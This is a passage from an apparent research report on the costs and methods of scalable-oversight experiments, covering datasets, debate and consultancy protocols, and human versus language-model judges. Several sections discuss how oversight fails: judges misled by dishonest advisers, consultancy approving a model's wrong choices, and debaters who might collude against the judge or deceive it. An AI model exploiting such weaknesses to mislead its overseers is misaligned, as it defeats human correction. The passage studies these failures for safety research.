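OpenAI and Ought had no ready-made question sets for oversight research. University groups may have stayed away from scalable oversight because they lacked such shared data, regardless of how much judges cost.

### One payment or many

A simple formula shows how much a shared question set can save. Suppose D is the cost of making the set, n is the number of experiments that use it, and V is what each experiment pays people for their verdicts. Then

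average cost of an experiment = D / n + V

The table uses invented sums of $60,000 for D and $15,000 for V. If a program can mark the answers, V is close to zero.

| Experiments that use the set | People give the verdicts | A program marks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $21,000 | $6,000 |
| 100 | $15,600 | $600 |

Sharing question sets makes automatically marked research very cheap, but it cannot bring the cost of a human experiment below V, because old verdicts are of little use for testing a new protocol. A judge's verdict after reading two short written arguments does not show what that judge would have decided after cross-examining the debaters. Collecting verdicts for four protocols would cost as much as the question set itself.

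### What universities paid for annotation

Academic language researchers were already buying human labour on this scale. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues at Stanford studied how to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), they wrote that a lack of large datasets had "dramatically limited" machine-learning research on this problem. The main existing sets had fewer than a thousand examples each. About 2,500 crowdworkers helped the Stanford team build one with 570,152 sentence pairs. Samuel Bowman, the first author, later led the debate studies at NYU.

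Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, also at Stanford, gave enough detail for an estimate of the wages. Crowdworkers wrote questions about 23,215 paragraphs from Wikipedia, at a recommended four minutes per paragraph and $9 an hour:

23,215 × 4/60 × $9 ≈ $13,900

Other workers gave at least two more answers to each of about a fifth of the questions, which would have added about $2,600. The total for 107,785 questions is about $16,500 before platform fees, a little less than the estimate for NYU's single-turn debate study.

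The answer to every SQuAD question is a phrase in the accompanying paragraph, so a program can mark a model's answers for free. The best model's score rose from 51.0% to 70.3% within months, while people scored 86.8%. Progress was similarly fast on *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), a set of 127,000 conversational questions built at Stanford with research awards from Facebook and Amazon and a gift from the Toyota Research Institute.

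Other sets of the period cost similar amounts. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) spent $60,000 on Mechanical Turk for the 96,567 questions in *DROP*, which require steps such as counting or subtraction. The project was a collaboration between universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, so the universities may not have paid the full amount. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) puts the cost of ROCStories, a collection of about 50,000 very short stories, at nearly $15,000.

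These figures count heavily against the strong form of the cost explanation. Academic groups could find tens of thousands of dollars for human labour, at least with corporate help, to build a dataset that hundreds of other researchers might use and cite. Spending the same money on debate judges produces one result about one set of rules. A funder or a doctoral student could reasonably prefer the dataset, so the limited return on debate experiments may have mattered more than their total cost.

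### How NYU made hard questions

QuALITY, the set behind the NYU debates, began as a test of whether models could understand long texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, produced it in four steps:

1. Freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read a story or article and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Two writers worked on every text.
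2. Five crowdworkers tried each question under time pressure. They had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five to choose an answer.
3. Three to five other crowdworkers read the whole text, answered the questions and said whether each one had a single best answer.
4. The team kept a question if most of the careful readers agreed on the answer and thought the question was clear. It labelled a question hard if most of the hurried workers had got it wrong.

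Of the 7,620 questions written, 6,737 were kept, and half of those were hard. Writers earned bonuses for hard questions, which brought their average pay to about $21 an hour. Careful readers earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority, which gave them a reason not to rush.

To measure human accuracy, the team had three new readers answer each of 367 questions. Their majority vote was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the hard questions. The hurried workers got about half their questions right, judging by the average bonus they earned. The best model at the time scored 55.4%.

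This gap between careful and hurried readers makes the set useful for oversight. An experimenter can make an ordinary person an expert by giving them the story, or a non-expert by withholding it, without hiring specialists such as physicists. The set has a flaw, though. One model scored 43.3% without seeing the texts, when guessing would give 25%, so some of the wrong answers must be recognizable without them. A judge could use the same clues and appear to have learned something from a debate.

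Pang and colleagues put the cost at $9.10 per question, including work on questions they discarded. That implies a total of about $61,000.

| Question set | Questions | Approximate labour cost | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 107,785 | $16,500 | $0.15 |
| DROP | 96,567 | $60,000 | $0.62 |
| QuALITY | 6,737 | $61,000 | $9.10 |

Checking the questions seems to have cost more than writing them. At the published rates, the careful readings come to about $23,500 and the hurried ones to about $14,000, together roughly 60% of the total. The project had the same funders as the single-turn debate study, none of which specialises in AI safety. A university group could therefore pay for excellent oversight data without having to persuade funders that oversight mattered.

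If missing data had been the main obstacle, QuALITY should have brought new groups into the field. NYU's single-turn debate study followed within about four months, and Anthropic's sandwiching experiment came out before the end of 2022, but Bowman co-wrote QuALITY, Anthropic's experiment and all three NYU debate studies. QuALITY clearly made these experiments easier for people who already wanted to run them, but it is much harder to show that researchers with no connection to Bowman entered the field because the set was free to download.

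### When models overtake the experts

Researchers at NYU, including Bowman, released GPQA in 2023 explicitly with oversight experiments in mind. Its main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were pursuing doctorates in the subject. Experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly educated people from other fields could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question, but they scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

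This gap is more realistic than the one in QuALITY, because half an hour of reading does not close it. It also makes the questions harder to produce, since only specialists can write or check them. Even after allowing for clear mistakes, the specialists disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of the questions, so some of the key may be wrong.

GPQA became much better known as a knowledge test for models than as material for oversight experiments. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored recruited experts on GPQA Diamond, a subset of especially well-checked questions. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on that subset.

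A sandwiching test stops working once the model outperforms the experts, because a non-expert can then score above 90% by copying its answers. Such a score shows only that the person trusted a model that happened to be right, and oversight is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Researchers can keep the test useful by using a weaker model or by having a strong model argue in consultancies or debates. These versions still need a reliable answer key, but not experts who can outperform the model. QuALITY should stay useful longer than GPQA as models improve, at least with human judges, because a judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the debaters however capable they become.

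### A shared benchmark that people had to score

A benchmark can also provide shared tasks but still need people to score every entry. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a Berkeley-led contest of this kind in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. Entrants trained systems to do four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen for farm animals, and build a house in the style of the surrounding village. The game has no score for any of these tasks, so people watched videos of two systems and chose the better attempt.

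This is closer to the 2016 version of scalable oversight than to the later one, because anyone who knows Minecraft can recognise a waterfall. But it clearly shows how human scoring limits a shared benchmark. The organisers called human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" and expected it to cost about $100 per submission, so they planned to pay for it only once, at the end.

During the contest, entrants had to rely on a public leaderboard based on their judgments of one another's videos, but too few people judged them. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. Without a reliable score, teams had trouble telling whether a change to their system had helped.

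The contest received 271 submissions from about 300 registered participants, while its sister contest, which the game scored automatically, received 1,190 from about 450. Shah and colleagues suspected that the low number was partly due to the lack of feedback, along with an awkward submission system and very difficult tasks. Paying judges $100 per submission to score all 271 would have cost $27,100. The cost of judging therefore made the project worse, though it did not prevent it.

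Entrants could also train their systems on live human feedback, and the organisers would supply up to ten hours of it when retraining the leading entries. None of the top teams took up the offer. The third-place team had planned to learn from human comparisons of clips, but ran short of time and replaced the human choices with simple rules, such as preferring any human player's clip to any clip from its own system. The resulting reward model did not visibly improve the system's play, so the team left it out.

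Scores from one year could not be reused the next, because each score depended on which other systems had entered, so the organisers had to buy new judgments in 2022. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describe replacing a small group of contractors with workers on Mechanical Turk. Submissions rose to 504, and the number of teams rose from 37 to 63. The number of teams that beat the organisers' starting system rose only from 10 to 11, and the organisers thought most of the newcomers were less experienced. Universities and companies in several countries still took part, so human scoring did not keep academics away.

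The organisers then tried to make the judgments reusable. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes 3,049 comparisons among 17 players, two of them human experts, together with the videos. The comparisons took 65 workers 273 hours, which would cost about $6,600 at the illustrative rate. A researcher can now compare a new system with the recorded players without paying for the old comparisons again.

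The new system still needs its own human judges, and the benchmark's rules require them for final results. Existing players appeared in an average of about 359 comparisons each, and each comparison took around five minutes. The same number of comparisons for a new system would take 32 hours and cost about $770. A university group could easily afford that once, but would hesitate to spend it after every change to an algorithm.

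### A score for comparing protocols

QuALITY and GPQA supply questions, but not a method for deciding which oversight protocol is best. Debate experiments usually compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after consultancy. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued that these experiments cannot show which protocol is best, because their results do not generalise to other protocols.

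Judge accuracy can be misleading if a model chooses which answer to defend. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet that choice on a sample of school mathematics problems, it picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge required to believe the model would therefore be very accurate without providing any oversight.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline, since a win for debate may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is often wrong. That is useful to know, but it gives little help in choosing between debate and a third protocol.

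Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that answer in a separate run. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from different runs.

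This judge looks useless when measured by accuracy, because they side with the model both times and so are right only half the time. But the positive score means the model still gains something by being honest, which matters if the judge's verdicts will be used to train it. A judge who believes everything gives probability 1 in both runs and correctly gets no credit, since the score is log(1) − log(1) = 0.

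Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also released a software package that calculates the score for any protocol a researcher can write as a short program. They tried it on 100 questions from GSM8K, an existing set of school mathematics problems. The models that argued were stronger than the judge, GPT-4o mini, and some could use a calculator. The team reported results with a version of the score that avoids infinite values. This version equals 2 × (p_true − p_false) and runs from −2 to 2.

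| What the judge gets | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No help | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions to the adviser (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate came out ahead, but its lead over a judge with no help was small for an experiment with 100 questions and a single judge model. More strikingly, the judge did much worse in consultancy, where it talked to an adviser, than it did alone, perhaps because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead it. If people react in the same way, experiments that compare debate only with consultancy make debate look better than it is. NYU's live debates may not have had this problem, since their judges could only have guessed without help.

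The benchmark depends on models that will argue reasonably well for a wrong answer when told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a model actually trying to deceive its judge might behave differently. The benchmark also does not fully test the explanation based on missing data, because it appeared only in 2025, when language models could already do the judging.

The experiment needed no paid judges and used publicly available questions, but the team still chose many of the settings, including the models, based on cost and the research credits it could get. Anthropic funded the project, whose first author was at the University of Warwick.

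## Language models in place of human judges

A model judge is a language model that gives verdicts in place of a human judge. It can judge a debate in seconds for about a cent, so if its verdicts are good enough, running another oversight experiment costs almost nothing.

The idea of using language models in place of human judges came partly from research on training chat assistants. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes simulating human raters with commercial language models, much as programs had stood in for raters in games and robotics. Training methods that did well with the simulated raters tended to do well with real ones. But the simulated raters only had to predict which of two replies people would like. A model judging a debate experiment must also lack the knowledge a human judge would lack, and be misled by roughly the same arguments.

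### What the judge sees

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a setup that several later groups adapted:

1. Two copies of a strong model read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, the question set behind the NYU debates. Each copy defends one of two answers to a question about the story.
2. The copies argue for three rounds. A program checks their quotations against the story and marks each one as verified or unverified.
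3. The judge reads the question, both answers and a transcript of at most 900 words, but not the story. It then picks an answer.
4. The researchers swap the order of the answers and ask again, because model judges often favour whichever answer comes first or second.
5. They compare both verdicts with the answer key.

For consultancy, they ran every question twice, once with the adviser defending the right answer and once with the adviser defending the wrong one:

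accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the adviser is right + accuracy when the adviser is wrong)

A judge that believes every adviser therefore scores 50%.

Two further tests put the results in context. In one, the judge answers with no help, and in the other it reads the whole story. The share of the gap that a protocol closes is

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

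Debate recovered about 60% of the gap.

Instead of hiding the story to make a judge less informed, researchers can use a weaker model as the judge. This is closer to the long-term problem of supervising systems that reason better than people do. Khan and colleagues tried this with Claude 2 judging debates between copies of GPT-4, on questions from exams and similar sources, and debate did not help. They suspected that the weaker model was too poor at weighing arguments.

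### The price of a verdict

Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. A 900-word debate with its question and instructions comes to roughly 2,000 tokens, and a verdict with a short explanation to about 300. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, list OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so one verdict costs

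2,000 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 + 300 × $15 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0095

Khan and colleagues also hired human judges, at $35 an hour. The judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, so their pay came to at least $35,000, or about $5.40 per judgment.

| Judge | Estimated cost of one verdict |
|---|---|
| Human judge, Khan and colleagues | $5.40 |
| Crowdworker, NYU's single-turn debates | $0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.0095 |
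| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.0029 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.0008 |

With model judges, writing the arguments costs more than judging them. A debater must read a story of about 7,000 tokens before each turn, so six turns by GPT-5.4 would cost about 15 cents. Khan and colleagues had their debaters write 16 drafts of each argument and kept the most persuasive, which would cost several times as much. Even so, the hypothetical experiment from the beginning would cost about $6 for 600 model verdicts, compared with $7,200 for human ones, plus at most $30 for 200 simple transcripts.

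Human marking remains expensive when researchers use it to check model judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models mark answers to 400 trivia questions from nine models, some of which were also markers. They reported that the main evaluation used $8 of OpenAI credits and ten hours of human marking. If all the credits went on GPT-4 Turbo's 3,600 verdicts, each verdict cost about a fifth of a cent. The human marking took about ten seconds per answer, which would cost nearly seven cents at the illustrative rate of $20 an hour plus a 20% fee.

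| Item | Whole project, including trials | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human marking | 75 hours | $1,800 |
| Graphics processors | 200 hours | $820 |
| OpenAI credits | $125 | $125 |

The processor estimate uses the Amazon price quoted for the Reddit summaries, about $4.10 per processor-hour. About two thirds of the human hours went into trials the team did not report. So even in a study of how well models can replace human markers, human labour would have been the largest expense if the team had paid for it at this rate.

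Low prices also let researchers ask the same model several times and average its scores. Lail and Markham, of the company Composo AI, tested this on 1,753 tasks in which a judge had to find the best of four replies. GPT-5.4 found it 71.7% of the time with one score per reply and 81.5% with the average of eight. Part of the improvement came from having fewer ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%. With one extra sentence about what to look for, the mini version also reached 81.5%, at about a quarter of the price. But averaging cannot remove an error that the model makes every time.

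### People and models judging the same debates

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with the other judges and for good written explanations. Using the correct answers to select judges would have defeated the purpose of studying supervision without an answer key. After five weeks of smaller trials, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 test questions over four weeks. The model results below are for GPT-4-Turbo.

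| Help available | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Both human and model judges did worst with no help and best with debate, a gain of 28 points for each. Consultancy, in which a single adviser helps the judge, gave people a gain of 18 points but the model only six. Someone who had tested only the model would have concluded that a single adviser barely helped, and would have put debate's advantage over consultancy at 22 points instead of the ten found with human judges.

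The accuracies give little information about how often people and the model agreed on particular questions. If people are right 88% of the time and the model 76%, and there are only two answers, they could agree on anywhere from 64% to 88% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 70%. For consultancy the possible range is wider, from 32% to 76%. An experimenter who wants to replace people needs to know whether the model gets the same questions wrong as people do, and similar average accuracies can't establish that.

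People judging debates were somewhat underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. When people were at least 75% sure, they were right 94% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict because the answers had swapped places, yet remained more than 98% sure.

Michael and colleagues suggested that their experiment at NYU succeeded because judges could question the debaters. But Khan and colleagues found that human judges in debate were equally accurate with and without this option. A model judge was less accurate when a model asked the questions. Asking questions may still matter more with human debaters.

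The 953 test verdicts account for about 15% of the human judgments. Most of the rest went into training and selecting judges, trying out designs and testing other conditions. As at NYU, no judge could see two questions about the same story, which left only 200 usable questions for human judges. The team could put the same 400 questions to a model as often as it liked.

### Nine tasks without human judges

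*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used language models instead of human judges to cut costs and test ideas faster. All 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so this is good evidence that the cost of human feedback affects research design even at a rich company.

The study tested six protocols on nine tasks, with 128 questions per task and about five million calls to language models. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. The other six hid nothing; five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one used images. In two of the six protocols, the judge answered alone, once with the article and once without it.

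Running the main comparison with human judges would have been expensive but possible. Each question would have needed one verdict for debate, two for consultancy and one for answering alone, plus one with the article if there was one. That comes to 4,992 verdicts, or about $27,000 at $5.40 each. But the team also varied the number of rounds, the way debaters took turns and several other settings, and each variation would have required more verdicts.

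Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. The harder test is whether the judge does better with a debate than by answering alone. All the debaters in this comparison were Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
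| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate therefore helped mainly when it gave the judge information the judge could not otherwise get. Even then, judges given the article itself did better. On the image task, debate made no significant difference compared with the judge answering alone.

Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. In consultancy, judges followed the model about equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. The consultancy result is a serious problem for using consultancy as a training method, because judges would approve the system's mistakes.

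The best argument for model judges is that they let researchers test a wide range of tasks. NYU's three studies all used the same set of reading questions, so nobody could tell from them that the benefit of debate might depend on hiding text from the judge. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that it is still uncertain whether people can follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman systems.

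### From a substitute to the real supervisor

By 2025, some researchers were treating the model judge as the supervisor itself rather than as a substitute for a person. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and two colleagues, all at MIT, defines scalable oversight as any process in which weaker AI systems monitor stronger ones. Under that definition, an experiment needs no human judges to be realistic.

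They studied debate and three other contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They rated each model's skill in each role with the formula used for chess ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer 400 Elo points behind wins about 9% of the time. In debate, the overseer is the judge. Models with greater general capability were better judges but not noticeably better debaters, which is encouraging for oversight. This pattern appeared on three of the four question sets, but each set had only 20 questions, so the individual results are rough.

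They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which each system checks a slightly stronger one, which helps to check the next if the check succeeds. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance of success each have about a 51% chance overall. For a final system 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate and no more than 13.5% for the other contests. Even debate would therefore fail almost half the time, which is too often for a safety method. The calculation also assumes that the debaters oppose each other instead of cooperating against the judge.

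Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Programs could check the answer, so the experiment needed no human judges or experts.

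The team scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows the change from a version in which the first model defended its solution and no critic replied.

| Debater and weaker judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
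| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. One critique gave most of debate's benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues rightly treat this as a hypothesis, since five pairs are too few to separate these two conditions from general ability. It could explain why Kenton and colleagues saw so little benefit when nothing was hidden from the judges, who may not have been good enough at checking claims.

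If the cost of human judges had been keeping universities out, cheap judges should have brought them in.

| Study | Judges | Where the authors worked |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People and models | Four of ten at University College London, the rest at companies and research organisations |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Models | All at Google DeepMind |
| Engels and colleagues (2025) | Models | All at MIT |
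| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | Models | Two at Palaestra Research, one of them with a Berkeley email address, and one independent |

Arnesen and colleagues at NYU and Pallavi Sudhir at Warwick also used model judges in this period. This fits the prediction but only weakly supports the cost explanation, because language models that could argue well became available for anyone to pay to use in the same years. Even a university group with plenty of money for human judges would have needed those models. The 2024 study that did hire people also had a lead author at a university.

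### Where people and models part ways

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers the most direct comparison since Khan's. It reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries chosen so that judges would not already know the answers. After a debate, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). As the title indicates, the weaker models did not benefit in the same way, so a researcher who relied on them would have rejected a protocol that helps people.

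The human result is promising, but part of it is weak. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so it provides no real evidence of a benefit there.

Prior knowledge is a particular problem with model judges because they are trained on so much text. A judge that already knows the answer can score well without using the debate. Kenton and colleagues warned that this was likely for BoolQ, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia articles. The QuALITY stories seem safer, since GPT-4-Turbo without help did no better than guessing.

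Other biases are easier to correct once researchers know about them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments, so they limited the length. Their judges also gave false quotations as much weight as verified ones until the team rewrote the instructions. Swapping the order of the answers corrects much of the preference for one position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that more accurate judges change their verdicts less often after a swap, but that the problem persists even in strong ones. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges' preferences also shift depending on which two answers they are comparing, and having them write down their criteria first helps substantially.

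Simple agreement rates can hide such faults. If people mark 80% of answers correct and a model does too, the two will agree 68% of the time even if the model marks at random. Thakur and colleagues therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement in this example, π is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. In the study, human markers scored 0.96 against the majority view and the best model scored 0.88, a notable gap for trivia questions with an answer key. Many of the models were too lenient, and some rejected answers that matched the key word for word.

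Several judges are no better than one if they all make the same mistakes. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time will reach a correct majority 78% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% if their errors always coincide. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that panels bring small gains for this reason. A judge may also share errors with the debaters, especially if they come from the same developer. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that models prefer the style of their own family. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of such a preference.

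Persuasion is probably the hardest problem to fix. Khan and colleagues gave human judges two weaker debaters that model judges had rated 139 points apart, a difference at which the better one should win about 69% of the time. The two produced very similar results with human judges, and Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. Liu and colleagues' experiment at Brown University shows some overlap, since tricks that had worked on models also swayed people. But the experiment could not have found tricks that work only on people, which a laboratory relying on model judges would miss.

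*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) had language models score debate speeches. Some agreed with human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other, although strong models tended to give lower scores. In experiments for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, two model judges were more accurate with a correct adviser but much less accurate with a misleading one, and their accuracy varied less with debate. Human judges in the earlier debate studies had the same trouble with dishonest advisers.

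### Judging research proposals

Much of the work that people hope to supervise lacks the answer key that debate experiments usually have. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers who labeled the pairs discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team kept only labels for which these researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

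Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model was barely distinguishable from guessing. An AI system that writes research proposals would therefore need much better model judges or human judges, who are expensive specialists.

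A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance. By their estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. More effort might well raise both figures. It is also unclear whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, because the labels are based on expert opinion, not results.

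### Using models to choose the human experiments

Despite these faults, model judges can still be useful if researchers use them only to choose which protocols to test with people. For that purpose, a judge can misestimate accuracy as long as it ranks the protocols in roughly the right order. Thakur and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model, often disagreed with people about individual answers but ranked the nine models that had produced those answers in almost the same order as people did. Even a program that only searched each answer for the expected phrase ranked the models well.

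Khan and colleagues used model judges to develop their debaters. They then ran seven small experiments with people before the main test, partly to check improvements that had looked promising with model judges.

The savings can be large. Suppose a group has 20 protocols and wants 256 verdicts on each, the number needed to tell 84% accuracy from 74%. At $5.40 per verdict, human judges would cost about $28,000. The group would also run out of questions, because 21 people who can each judge 200 stories only once can give at most 4,200 of the 5,120 verdicts. Using GPT-5.4 to screen all 20 protocols would cost about $800 if they were simple debates, and testing the best three with human judges would cost another $4,100.

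The screen could discard something that works only for people. In Khan's experiment, it would have underrated both consultancy and letting judges ask questions, which didn't hurt human judges' performance. A group could estimate how often this happens by also testing three randomly chosen rejects with people, for another $4,100. The total would still be about a third of the cost of testing everything with people.

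## Weak models, closed access, incentives and grants as other explanations

Using language models as judges cut the price of a verdict to about a cent, but only once the models could follow an argument. Academic researchers may therefore have been waiting for better models rather than cheaper human judges. They may also have lacked access to models that companies already had, expected those companies to do the work anyway, or been unable to get funding.

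### Models too weak to need supervising

A model has to be good at something before supervising it becomes difficult. According to Cotra, researchers had no access to such models until about 2019 for what she called fuzzy tasks, whose results no program can score. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero already played Go better than any person, but a program can determine who won a game of Go, so nobody has to judge the moves. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a better test case. Cotra thought it had learned enough about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. No program could score that advice, and GPT-3 tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best answer it could.

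She added that researchers had largely settled their plans for AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) before such experiments were possible, and that many had therefore not given the experiments much thought.

The early experiments fit the weak-models explanation, since OpenAI's physics debates and Ought's film-review trial used people in every role. In 2021, Cotra warned that models might still be too weak to help evaluators or take part in a debate, but thought this could change within a couple of years. The following year, Bowman and colleagues considered the results of their sandwiching experiment an encouraging sign that researchers could study oversight with existing models.

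Weak models did not make experiments impossible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggests in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, that people can carry out a protocol if language models are not yet capable enough. Using people adds $14,400 to the cost of the experiment in the hypothetical case with 600 judgments. The apparent shortage of capable models is therefore partly a cost of human labour, though a sum of that size can hardly explain why most universities stayed away. Weak models also can't explain the neglect of the 2016 version of the problem, which researchers could have started on with a simulated cart and pole.

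### Access from outside the companies

Some models were good enough before outsiders could use them. A company can give outsiders access by letting them send text to a model on its own computers, usually for a fee, or by publishing the model's weights (its parameters), so that anyone with enough computing power can run and retrain it. The table lists some of the main releases.

| Date | What researchers outside the company could use |
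|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Weights of Google's T5, with up to 11 billion parameters |
| June 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 through an interface, for approved applicants |
| November 2021 | The same interface without a waiting list |
| May 2022 | Weights of Meta's OPT, the largest version (175 billion parameters) on request |
| March 2023 | The model behind ChatGPT through a paid interface |
| July 2023 | Weights of Meta's Llama 2, including versions trained for chat |

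A professor with T5 and a few graphics processors could have attempted a smaller version of OpenAI's Reddit study before 2021. That study had succeeded with models smaller than the largest T5, and its human comparisons were public. The largest T5 also met Cotra's recommendation to start with a model of well over a billion parameters, and she pointed out that retraining an existing model costs orders of magnitude less than building one from scratch. The attempt might have gone badly because T5 was a different kind of model, but lack of access would not have been the reason.

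Nobody could hold a useful conversation with T5, however, so it was no help for sandwiching with a chat assistant or for debates in which models write the arguments. Lack of access is a good explanation for the delay in these two kinds of experiment. It explains the delay in debates between people much less well, because NYU's two 2022 studies needed no language model.

Researchers who are allowed to use a model may still be unable to afford it. The Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI launched with other backers in 2025, offered credits for computing and for companies' models. In *The Alignment Project*, AISI described these credits as enabling experiments "beyond typical academic reach". The fund's organisers evidently thought that universities were short of money for models, a cost separate from that of human feedback.

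### The argument that companies will do it anyway

A researcher with money and a good model may still decide that scalable oversight is the wrong thing to work on. David Krueger, who had earlier studied when a learning system should accept a penalty to see a reward, argued against it in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* (2023). He thought people should make AI systems reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge without help from advanced AI, rather than build an "AI CEO", a system that takes on work too complex for them to judge. On this view, scalable oversight seems to be mostly research that makes AI more capable.

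Krueger also worried about circular reasoning. If people trust a system because an AI assistant helped them check it, they need a reason to trust the assistant, and he didn't think anyone had worked out how to build the first safe assistant.

He acknowledged the usual reply that someone else will do the research if safety researchers don't, but urged "extreme caution" with it. At some point a single researcher's decision can shift what a whole community considers acceptable, and it is hard to predict when.

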